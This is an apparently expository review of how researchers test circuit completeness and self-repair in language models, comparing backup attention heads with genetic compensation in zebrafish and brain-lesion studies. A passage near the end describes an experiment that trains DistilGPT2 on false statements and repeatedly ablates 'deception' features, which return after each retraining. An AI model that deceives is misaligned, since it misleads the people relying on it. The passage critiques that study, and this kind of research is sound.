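*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between noising and denoising to identify gates automatically. It runs an existing circuit-finding method twice, once with each kind of patching, and compares the connections selected. It labels connections that appear only under noising as AND, only under denoising as OR, and under both as additive.

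They tried this on GPT-2 small with the IOI task, then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much of that component's effect on the output remained. They used KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The last column applies the interaction formula to their figures.

| Gate | Both connections intact | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction |
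|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 | +0.26 |
| Additive | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.00 | +0.03 |

The results match the three ideal gates closely, partly because of how Chen and colleagues chose the connections. They had already put a connection in the OR group because noising it had little effect.

Their analysis also explains why circuit-finding methods miss redundant parts. Some methods search greedily, testing one connection at a time and permanently removing it if the output barely changes. Suppose connections A and B feed an OR gate. If the search tests A first, it removes A because B still produces the behaviour, then keeps B because the behaviour now fails without it. If it tests B first, it keeps only A. A circuit with one connection from each OR gate can therefore be faithful without being complete. Other methods estimate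 the effect of each connection while all the others are intact, so they find neither A nor B.

Using noising and denoising together at most doubles the computation and finds more of what the model relies on. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 2,000 connections, found with a method that estimates each connection separately. GPT-2 small still got 35% of the IOI prompts right after they removed the circuit found with noising alone, but 14% after they removed the one found with both kinds of patching. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since adopted the combined approach.

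The gates also fit the published IOI circuit to some extent. The heads feeding an OR gate nearly always have the same role, as when several Induction heads feed one S-Inhibition head. AND gates tend to combine heads with different roles. For example, an Induction head needs input from both a Duplicate Token head and a Previous Token head.

Estimates of how common each gate is vary with the method. A greedy method found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive connections, while a method that learns which connections to keep found mostly additive ones. The labels also depend on how many connections the researcher keeps from each run. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some additive connections will appear only in the noising circuit and look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits about the same size.

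They acknowledge that the method cannot recognise other kinds of gate, such as XOR, which is on when exactly one input is on. Noising or denoising either input changes an XOR gate's output, so the method would label both connections additive. Removing both inputs would expose the mistake. The output is 0 with both inputs on or both removed, but 1 with only one removed, so the interaction is 0 − (−1) − (−1) = +2.

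### Interactions hidden in patching scores

A single component can also interact with the rest of the model. Let A be one attention head and B be everything else that differs between the clean and corrupted runs. Denoising A alone then gives the effect of removing both minus the effect of removing B, so

I(A,B) = effect of denoising A − effect of noising A

The two kinds of patching give a head the same score only if this interaction is zero. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove the equivalent result for transformers in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), but define the interaction with the opposite sign. They also measured the interaction for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 IOI prompts and corrupted versions with three unrelated names. The table shows six of these heads, with interactions converted to the sign used here and all effects given as changes in the logit difference.

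| Head | Role | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | +2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | −0.47 | 1.09 | +1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.11 | 0.48 | +0.37 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.54 | 0.00 | −0.54 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.08 | 0.02 | −1.06 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | 1.21 | −0.02 | −1.24 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks twelfth under noising. Noising head 9.6 slightly improves the model's performance. The four Backup Name Movers that most resemble Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising. Denoising misses other parts of the circuit. The published circuit has 26 heads, and the top 26 under noising include all nine of its Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads, while the top 26 under denoising include only one. These effects are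 averages, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the denoising effect varies from prompt to prompt by more than its average size.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters here because the interaction cannot exceed a certain size:

size of interaction ≤ change in A × change in B × curvature of the later computation

The interaction depends on how far the activations move between the clean and corrupted runs, and on curvature, which is how far the later layers depart from adding up their inputs. If the two prompts are very similar, the activations move little, so the interaction must be small. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, the noising and denoising rankings had a correlation of 0.92. With three new names it was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. But swapping the names also hides part of the circuit, because all four Induction heads then fall out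 of the top 26 under noising.

### What the sign of an interaction means

A positive interaction is evidence of redundancy, but not proof. The Negative Name Movers lower the logit of the correct name, partly because of signals from the S-Inhibition heads. Noising Negative Name Mover 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 once S-Inhibition head 8.6 is gone. The pair therefore has an interaction of +0.63, but the heads are not substitutes, because 8.6 helps the model and 10.7 hurts it.

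A head's interaction with the rest of the model also does not show which heads can substitute for it. Head 10.10 behaves like a Name Mover and has a positive interaction with everything else combined, but its effect hardly changes when the three Name Movers are removed. Backup head 10.2 has a much smaller interaction with the rest of the model, but its effect increases from 0.05 to 0.31 when they are removed.

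Testing pairs can also correct a published account of a circuit. Hanna and colleagues had described the early MLP blocks in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a later year mostly as a chain, in which each block relies on earlier ones. A chain should produce negative interactions, and most pairs do show them. But ablating the block in layer 1 lowers the logit difference by 0.374, ablating the block in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. That is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, a positive interaction, so the two blocks seem to do partly the same work.

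Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million individual cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed 4,065 learned features from one of its layers, one at a time, and measured the effects on features in three later layers. Removing a typical feature significantly changed 284 others, and only eight features had no significant effect. Eight of the 20 features with the most effects did not match any known biological process, so selecting features by their labels would have missed them.

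Kendiukhov then removed eight sets of three related features. On average, removing all three together had about 0.59 times the sum of their separate effects. An earlier study of pairs had found a ratio of 0.74. The joint effect was larger than the sum in seven of 5,000 cases.

Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, and the features' effects do overlap. But if the features could replace one another, as in an OR gate, removing all three should do more damage than the sum of the separate effects. The joint effect was smaller than the sum, which is a negative interaction, as in a chain or an AND gate. A chain is quite plausible here because each set contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier features could feed the later ones. The results also do not support Kendiukhov's conclusion that the model has no gates that need several of these features at once, since removing the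 inputs to an AND gate would produce the same pattern.

### The number of sets to test

With N components, there are 2^N possible sets to remove, counting the empty one. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triplets and about 2 × 10^43 sets of any size. Testing every pair is practical in a model this small, and testing every triplet may be, but testing every set is impossible.

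For larger collections of features, even testing every pair can take years. Removing 4,065 features from one layer of Geneformer, one at a time, took 17.7 hours on a single laptop. At the same speed, removing every pair would take about four years, and every triplet more than 5,000 years. Faster hardware would help, but Geneformer has 17 other layers.

Denoising finds the parts of a simple OR gate without testing combinations, but it can miss parts of other arrangements. Suppose a behaviour needs either A and B together or C and D together. Noising any one of the four has no effect, because the other pair still works. Denoising any one of them has no effect either, because its partner is still corrupted. Both scans would miss all four components, even though the behaviour depends entirely on them. Noising A and C together would break the behaviour, but a researcher would need a reason to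 try that pair.

Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Movers by removing the Name Movers as a group, which they had reason to do because they already knew what the Name Movers did. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using measured interactions to choose which sets to test next. Either approach can find substitutes, but a search that finds none rules them out only among the sets it covered. In the predicted worm circuit with six neurons and four muscles, a search would find nothing until it tested triplets.

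## How does a system compensate for a lost component?

Compensation occurs when removing one part of a system changes what other parts do. In neural networks, researchers call it self-repair. It complicates any claim of necessity, because the experimenter sees the effect of the loss mixed with the effect of the response. Parts can also be redundant without compensation, as with two similar muscle genes in zebrafish, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. Fish without a working *smyd1b* develop muscle disease, and making them produce extra *smyd1a* rescues them. But losing *smyd1b* does not switch *smyd1a* on, according to *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart*, so the fish get ill despite having a potential substitute.

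### Genetic compensation in zebrafish

Geneticists can knock a gene down instead of permanently knocking it out. A knockdown leaves the gene intact but temporarily reduces its product. In zebrafish, researchers usually do this with a morpholino, a short synthetic strand that binds to the gene's messenger RNA (mRNA), the copy from which cells make protein.

In 2015, Kok and colleagues reported that many zebrafish mutants lack the defects that others had seen after knockdown, although one would expect a permanent loss from mutation to do more harm than a temporary one from knockdown. *Systematic genome editing of the genes on zebrafish Chromosome 1 by CRISPR/Cas9* later reported that fish with a mutation in the gene *dpy30* had no obvious problem forming blood cells, even though knocking down the gene had disrupted their formation.

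The simplest explanation is that morpholinos are toxic or hit the wrong targets, in which case the knockdown defects are weak evidence of what the gene does. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* summarises another explanation, which Rossi and colleagues proposed in 2015. They studied *egfl7*, a gene active in the lining of blood vessels. Knocking it down caused severe vessel malformations, while mutants had no obvious defects. In the mutants, but not after knockdown, a related group of genes called Emilins were more active and may have made up for the loss. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, date the first report of compensation for a knockout to 1969, in yeast.

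Giving the morpholino to mutants can help separate the two explanations. A mutant has almost no normal product left to reduce, so any harm the morpholino does must be a side effect. If side effects cause all the defects, the morpholino should harm mutants as much as normal fish. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* describes this test for *tmem33*, a gene involved in blood vessel growth, at a dose too low to significantly activate *p53*, whose activation is a common sign of morpholino toxicity. After the injection, arteries between the body segments grew longer in the mutants than in fish with at least one working copy of the gene. Some of the damage in normal fish must therefore come from losing *tmem33* itself, and the mutants were protected even though they had lost it too.

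Each explanation is probably right for some genes. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a 2024 review, attributes many of the discrepancies to toxic or off-target effects but accepts that some mutants compensate.

In 2019 El-Brolosy and colleagues traced cells' compensation for a mutated gene to the gene's damaged mRNA rather than to the missing protein. Many mutations put a stop signal too early in the gene, and cells destroy mRNA that contains such an early signal. The decay of this mRNA then increases the activity of related genes. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports the same pattern for the zebrafish gene *appb*. Two related genes became more active only if the mutant mRNA decayed, regardless of how much of the protein the fish had.

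Two mutations that disable the same gene can therefore have different effects. *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes three strains of roundworm with an early stop signal in the gene *unc-89*. All three looked normal, and a related gene was more active than usual. The researchers then deleted the beginning of *unc-89*, including part of the region that switches it on, which stopped the worms from making most forms of its mRNA. These worms grew poorly and had fertility problems. Anyone who studied only the first three strains could have concluded that the gene was unnecessary.

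Researchers still disagree about the molecular details. *Upf3a but not Upf1 mediates the genetic compensation response induced by leg1* finds that compensation for one gene does not need Upf1, a key protein in the usual route of mRNA decay. *Repurposing of the enhancer-promoter communication underlies the compensation of Mesp2 by Mesp1* finds that, in mice, *Mesp1* compensates for its neighbour *Mesp2* without mRNA decay. Compensation also depends on age. The *appb* study found compensation between the equivalent human genes in cells that were just starting to become neurons, but not in more mature cells or in the brains of adult zebrafish.

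### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

An ablation is more like a knockdown than a mutation, since it is sudden and leaves the weights intact. Language models compensate for ablations anyway. The Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small were the first known case.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a model with 7 billion parameters. They compared two measures of a layer's importance: its direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the answer's logit, and the drop in that logit when the layer is ablated. Ablation removes the direct effect and also stops later layers from using the layer's output, so one would expect the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect. On prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, it was usually smaller.

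In two examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer, and some later MLP blocks that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads, though the repair was only partial. Compensation does not require dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and might therefore encourage it to develop backups. GPT-2's design includes dropout, but the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it and still compensated.

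Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the answer's logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the later components overcompensated, and the logit rose.

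### Rescaling and weaker opposition

Rushing and Nanda expected later heads and MLP blocks to do nearly all the repair. Some of it came from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its size, S. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that remains. If no other component responds, then

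change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the answer's logit is 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so rescaling by 2% offsets more than a third of the head's contribution.

In one head of a small model, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the ratio was above 1 for 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, and for all of them when it was replaced with zero. Across many layers and models, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide. LayerNorm does the same division on every prompt and would amplify a wrong answer just as readily, so it isn't a backup.

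Ablating one component can also weaken the effect of later components that oppose it. Suppose one component adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair in this way. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP block, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Which neurons did so depended on the prompt.

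The Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit behave similarly. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies head 10.7, which lowers the logit of whatever token the model is already about to predict. Without the Name Movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses it less. The two Negative Name Movers account for 39% of the self-repair after researchers ablate the Name Movers. The Backup Name Movers respond through a different mechanism.

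Rushing and Nanda suggest a possible mechanism in which several heads can each move a name, and the earliest to do so also leaves a signal in the residual stream that the name has been moved. They found that the backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, and that they also started moving names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. In their experience, however, the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token.

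### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the search for backups into a general method. The researcher first chooses a set of components to remove, called S. In the IOI circuit, S is the three Name Movers. The method then has three steps:

1. With S in place, ablate each other head by itself and measure how much the model's output changes.
2. Remove S, ablate each other head as well, and measure how much further the output changes.
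3. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the heads by the result.

The score for a head u is therefore

growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect across the logits of every possible next token. They subtract any shift that all the tokens share, square what is left, and give more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns a higher probability. The researcher does not need to know the right answer to use this measure. A head whose effect is the same size in both conditions scores zero, however large that effect is.

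The comparison also avoids some of the computation needed to test combinations. The change in a head's effect is the sum of its interactions with every member of S and every group of members. For the 141 heads outside S, the method requires 283 runs over the prompts. Testing each head with each Name Mover separately would take 567 and still miss interactions among three or more heads.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model cannot always reveal a backup. In their example, the strength of a signal in the output is

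signal = q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 if S is present and 0 if it is gone, and b is 1 if the backup is running and 0 if it is ablated. This is an OR gate, so ablating the backup changes nothing while S is present, and neither does altering it slightly. In the intact model, the backup therefore looks exactly like another component that is just as active but has no effect on the output. Only once S is gone does ablating the backup remove the signal.

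Backups in real models are sometimes easier to detect. Gong and colleagues could find most of the IOI backups in the intact model by looking for heads whose outputs rise and fall with those of the Name Movers, or for heads that attend to the right name. Their proof covers only measurements of one component at a time, so it doesn't apply to the first method, and the second requires knowing what a Name Mover does.

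#### What happens when the Name Movers go

On the IOI prompts, the intact model's logit for the right name was 2.57 higher than for the wrong one. Removing the three Name Movers reduced this difference only to 2.29. The table shows how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after the removal.

| Heads | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
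| 8 Backup Name Movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The eight named backups supply only about half of the compensation. Their contribution roughly triples, but the total contribution of the other heads changes by just as much, going from negative for the correct name to slightly positive. This group includes the Negative Name Movers, so much of its change probably comes from those heads suppressing the correct name less.

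Removing the eight backups alone lowered the logit difference by 0.30, and removing the Name Movers alone lowered it by 0.28. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30, which is 0.72 more than the sum of the two separate effects. By the interaction formula, the two groups are strongly redundant.

Gong and colleagues used AUC to measure how well their score found the eight backups. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, while the best standard method for estimating each head's importance in the intact model scored 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the Name Movers gave 0.758, so the subtraction makes a large difference. But only four of the top eight heads were on the published list of backups.

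Wang and colleagues made that list by removing the Name Movers, so it might favour a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list of five backups using only the intact model. Their method found these even more reliably, with an AUC of 0.983. They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the Name Movers in depth and in how much removing them changed the output. Removing these sets instead of the Name Movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, which shows that the backups respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular rather than to any damage of that size.

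Next they tested whether the heads they had found made the circuit more complete. They compared how much removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference in the full model and in the circuit running alone. The gap between the two drops was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and 0.24 after they added the method's top eight heads. Adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50. But ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave a gap of 0.18, although just one of the top eight was a published backup. A small gap therefore does not show that the added heads are the right ones. The test also removes only one set of heads, while Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness requires the circuit to match the full model after the removal of any of many sets.

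Evidence from other behaviours and models is weaker. In twelve tests on GPT-2 small, a head's score correlated positively with how much it contributed to the repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues used the method to choose ten heads to remove along with four induction heads. Removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads in every model, but more than removing the next ten induction heads in only five. The method also needs someone to supply S, so it can find the backup only for a circuit that is already known.

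### Blocking the response

An increase in a head's output after an ablation does not prove that the increase preserves the behaviour. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers and held the backup heads' outputs at their values from the intact run. The backups still made their normal contribution but could not respond to the loss. Any further fall in the logit difference measures how much their response had compensated for it.

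Freezing the eight published backups lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. The table compares this with other sets of eight heads.

| How the eight heads were chosen | Published backups among them | Further fall when frozen |
|---|---|---|
| The published list | 8 | 0.57 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 |
| Outputs that vary with the Name Movers' | 3 | 1.97 |
| Best standard method on the intact model | 0 | 1.36 |
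| At random | 0.25 on average | 0.27 |

Some of the largest falls came from sets of heads with few or no published backups, probably because of the Negative Name Movers. These heads suppress the correct name, and freezing one keeps that suppression at full strength when it would otherwise have weakened. Another ranking, which regularly included the Negative Name Mover 10.7, produced a fall of 1.62. Freezing therefore shows that a set of heads helps to hide the damage, but not whether those heads take over the lost component's job or suppress the correct name less.

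When Gong and colleagues froze LayerNorm's rescaling by fixing the number it divides by, the published backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, and the method separated them from other heads more cleanly, with an AUC of 0.983. LayerNorm therefore contributes to self-repair in this circuit but is not the main cause of the backups' response.

Geneticists have done a comparable experiment in zebrafish. Fish with a mutation in *bag3*, a gene that protects heart and skeletal muscle, look healthy. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* reports that blocking the decay of damaged mRNA caused heart and muscle defects in these mutants but not in normal fish. The comparison with normal fish is essential because blocking mRNA decay could do harm by itself. The corresponding control in a neural network is freezing heads in the intact model, which by definition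 changes nothing.

### Do backups switch on?

"Backup" and "self-repair" both suggest a component that is idle until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the response is there all along and that ablation merely reveals it. They tested this by weakening a signal gradually. In GPT-2 small, they moved the outputs of Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps towards the values from a prompt with the two names exchanged. They call the position on this scale λ. It is 1 for the normal output, 0 halfway, and −1 when the exchange is complete. At each step they measured how much each later head contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

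contribution = constant + γ × λ

A negative γ means that the head contributes more as the Name Movers' signal weakens. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would instead stay flat and then rise suddenly.

Seven of the ten circuit heads in the last two layers followed a straight line with a negative slope, γ. Head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, so halving the distance to the exchanged signal raised its contribution by nearly 0.9. The next steepest was −0.127, for a Backup Name Mover. Two other backups showed no measurable response. The other Negative Name Mover, head 11.10, followed a curve, but the curve became a line when Ahmad and colleagues also replaced the output of head 10.7, which strongly affects head 11.10.

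Gong and colleagues' measurements support a gradual response. They reduced the Name Movers' output by a quarter at a time and, at each step, measured how much ablating a typical backup lowered the logit difference. The drops were almost evenly spaced, at 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The first is for the intact model, so the backups are not completely dormant there.

These results are evidence against a sudden switch, but they don't show that every backup opposes the Name Movers in the intact model. A negative γ shows only that a head contributes less when the Name Movers contribute more, which is close to what people mean by a backup. Head 10.7 lowers the right name's logit on normal prompts, which is separate evidence that it opposes the Name Movers. The straight line is also only an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues checked it at points between those they used to fit it, where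 a gentle curve would have fit as well or better.

They found the same pattern in four larger models judging whether statements were true. One or two neurons carried just over half of the signal in each model. Of 81 later components that they picked for writing words related to truth or falsity, 52 opposed that signal and 16 reinforced it. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. That makes sense because deleting a neuron's output often makes the stream smaller, while replacing it with its value on another prompt need not.

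Components often oppose each other even when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream, and more strongly when the previous layer had written more. Removing a layer from such a model would also remove the next layer's correction, which would look like self-repair. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern cannot explain the IOI backups, though individual heads in GPT-2 do oppose each other.

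### Compensation with and without learning

Zebrafish and language models can both compensate for a lost component without detecting that its function is missing. Broken mRNA triggers compensation in zebrafish, while in a language model, later components perform their usual computations on a residual stream that the loss has changed.

Compensation in a neural network otherwise has little in common with compensation in an organism. A network with fixed weights compensates within one forward pass, the single computation that turns a prompt into a prediction. The compensation ends when the researcher restores the component, and repeating the ablation on the same prompt reproduces it. An organism can change its gene activity over hours or days, develop differently from the start, and relearn a lost skill with its remaining tissue. A healthy mutant may therefore differ substantially from the animal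 the geneticist set out to study, whereas an ablated model is the same model with one altered activation.

Retraining a network after removing some of its parts comes closer to the biological case. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, taught small language models to recognise names of people, places and organisations. They then ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names, removed the top half by setting their weights to zero, and resumed training on the same task. In DistilBERT, the F1 score, which combines how many names the model finds with how often it is right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two more passes through the training data raised it to 0.915. Neurons in earlier layers had started to respond to place names, and many had responded to similar words before.

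Losing any half of its neurons would probably cripple a model, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of an effect specific to place names. Lo and colleagues did run a random control in another model, DistilGPT2. Removing the chosen half lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The chosen neurons mattered less than random ones, so at least in DistilGPT2 there was little sign that the model had lost a concept it could relearn.

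Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, repeated the cycle of removal and retraining ten times, also in DistilGPT2. The target was deception, defined here as giving a false statement when prompted for one. In each cycle, Kapelko found up to 50 learned features that were more active on false statements than on true ones, removed them, and trained the model on false statements for five more passes. The activity of deception features fell sharply after every removal and recovered during every round of training. Meanwhile, the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, rose from 41.5 to 56.5.

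Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with its general language ability. The experiment is weak evidence for either claim. The score measures features inside the model, not whether its statements are false. Training only on false statements would teach the behaviour to almost any network, even one without backups for it. Most of the rise in perplexity came during that narrow training, which can damage a model's other abilities on its own. Kapelko suggests removing random features as a control. Running the same training without removing anything would be a second control.

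A closer match to the zebrafish mutants would be to remove a component before training begins, or to retrain the damaged model on general text that does not single out the lost behaviour. If the behaviour came back, an earlier finding that the component was necessary would still hold, because ablation tests what a trained model depends on with its present weights. Retraining tests whether the model could learn to do without the component. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability for good needs to know this, since anyone who can change the weights can also retrain the model.

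## Does the intervention put the system in a state it never enters by itself?

Compensation makes a lost part look less important than it was. An intervention can also make a part look more important than it was, if the sudden loss stops healthy parts from doing their own work. Neuroscientists found this problem when they compared two ways of switching off the same brain region. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem whenever they choose a value to replace an activation.

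### When silencing and lesions disagree

A lesion is permanent, while drugs and light can silence tissue for milliseconds to days. Many neuroscientists prefer temporary silencing because it gives the animal less time to compensate. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared the two methods in rats and zebra finches (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*). Hong, Lacefield and colleagues (2018) compared them in mice that felt for a pole with a single whisker (*Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex*), and Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) in mice that watched for faint patterns on a screen (*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*).

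| Animal and area | Behaviour | Temporary silencing | Permanent lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat, motor cortex | Two timed lever presses | Severe deficit | No deficit when first tested, 5 to 10 days later |
| Zebra finch, Nif (a small area that feeds the song system) | Learned song | Severely degraded song | Normal song two days later, when the birds first sang again |
| Mouse, barrel cortex (the touch area for whiskers) | Detecting a pole | Partial deficit | Partial deficit the next day, gone by the second session |
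| Mouse, primary visual cortex (V1) | Detecting faint patterns | Severe deficit | Deficit the next day, with most of the ability back within 10 days |

The rats had to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each developed its own sequence of paw movements. Most of the lesion results for this task come from an earlier study by the same laboratory. Muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, disrupted the movements even though it reached much less tissue than the lesions had destroyed. One rat that received both treatments did badly under the drug but performed as well as before ten days after losing its motor cortex. Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the presses, although the same light caused no visible movement in a resting rat.

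Two explanations fit this pattern. One is disturbance, in which other areas do the task but rely on steady input from the silenced area and fail when that input suddenly stops. After a lesion they adjust, and the behaviour returns. The other is compensation, in which the silenced area does the task, and after a lesion the animal manages with a different area. To tell them apart, researchers have recorded from the areas downstream, varied how much practice the animal gets, and silenced the same area again after the animal has recovered.

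#### Evidence for disturbance

The best evidence for disturbance comes from the finches. Nif excites HVC, an area that generates the timing of the song. When Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds produced something like the babbling of young finches, with syllable lengths similar to those of birds that have lost HVC. The drug had probably not leaked into HVC, because the same dose had no effect when injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC.

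They then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, HVC's background activity fell sharply and then recovered over several hours. The song was back to normal by the second day. By the third, HVC's activity during song differed from its earlier pattern by no more than the normal drift in recordings. Across all eleven birds, HVC changed more when the lesion destroyed more of Nif.

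Neurons can adjust their own excitability when their input changes, a process called homeostasis. In a computer model of HVC as a chain of neurons, removing the input from Nif made activity travel slowly and often stop early, and homeostasis restored it. The birds' songs also slowed and broke off early before recovering. The model shows only that homeostasis could explain the recovery. Hong and colleagues note that failed attempts at singing might also have helped. But the five birds that lost Nif on both sides did not sing on the day after surgery, and their first songs after surgery already resembled their old ones.

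#### Evidence for compensation

The whisker experiment is harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues used light to block about 95% of the spikes in the barrel cortex's excitatory neurons. The mice detected the pole less often, but still did better than chance. Lesions had a similar effect for one session. Recovery apparently required experience with the task, since eight mice given a longer rest of three days still did badly in their first session and recovered only afterwards.

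That looks like compensation, but other results count against it. Performance jumped between the first and second sessions instead of improving gradually within one, and the mice did not make up for the loss by touching the pole harder or more often. Mice that lost their barrel cortex before any training learned the task about as quickly as intact mice. Damage to part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, prevented recovery, but the striatum could have been doing the task all along or have taken over after the cortex was lost. Hong and colleagues lean towards disturbance but do not rule out redundancy.

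Quintana and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between the explanations in V1. They first silenced V1 on a third of trials, then throughout every session for six days, then on a third of trials again. The mice had largely recovered by the first full day of continuous silencing. If the downstream areas had adjusted to doing without V1, occasional silencing should no longer have hurt performance. But the deficit returned on the first day of the final stage.

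The mice did not start each day of continuous silencing badly, which they should have done if the downstream areas had lost their adjustment overnight, when V1 was active. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use V1 for this task, switch to another route when V1 is unavailable for long enough, and switch back when it returns. Continuous light suppressed only 76% of V1's activity on average, so the mice might have learned to use the remainder. But mice with V1 lesions also recovered much of their ability, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

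So disturbance better explains the Nif result and compensation better explains the V1 result, while either could explain the barrel cortex result. The answer also depends on the task. *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance* reports that destroying the patch of cortex for one or two whiskers permanently harmed mice's ability to tell where an object was, but not their ability to tell whether one was there.

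Slonina and colleagues suggest that temporary silencing is better for showing what a brain area normally takes part in, and that lesions are better for showing what an animal cannot do without.

#### A network never recovers from the shock

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the finches with self-repair in language models. HVC's response made Nif look more important for singing than it is, while the Backup Name Movers make the Name Movers look less important than they are.

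A network with fixed weights also cannot recover as the finch did by its second day. If an ablation deprives later layers of a steady input, they do not adjust to the loss. A researcher can avoid part of this problem by choosing a better replacement value. Muscimol removed both the information in Nif's signals and the steady excitation that HVC needed. Replacing a head's output with its average removes the information specific to the prompt but keeps what the head contributes on every prompt. Neuroscientists have no easy way to do this to a brain area.

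### Natural and unnatural activity

In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) treat the activity of a group of neurons as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. During a given task, activity occupies only part of this space, which they call the intrinsic manifold. An intervention can move the activity to another point on the manifold or off it.

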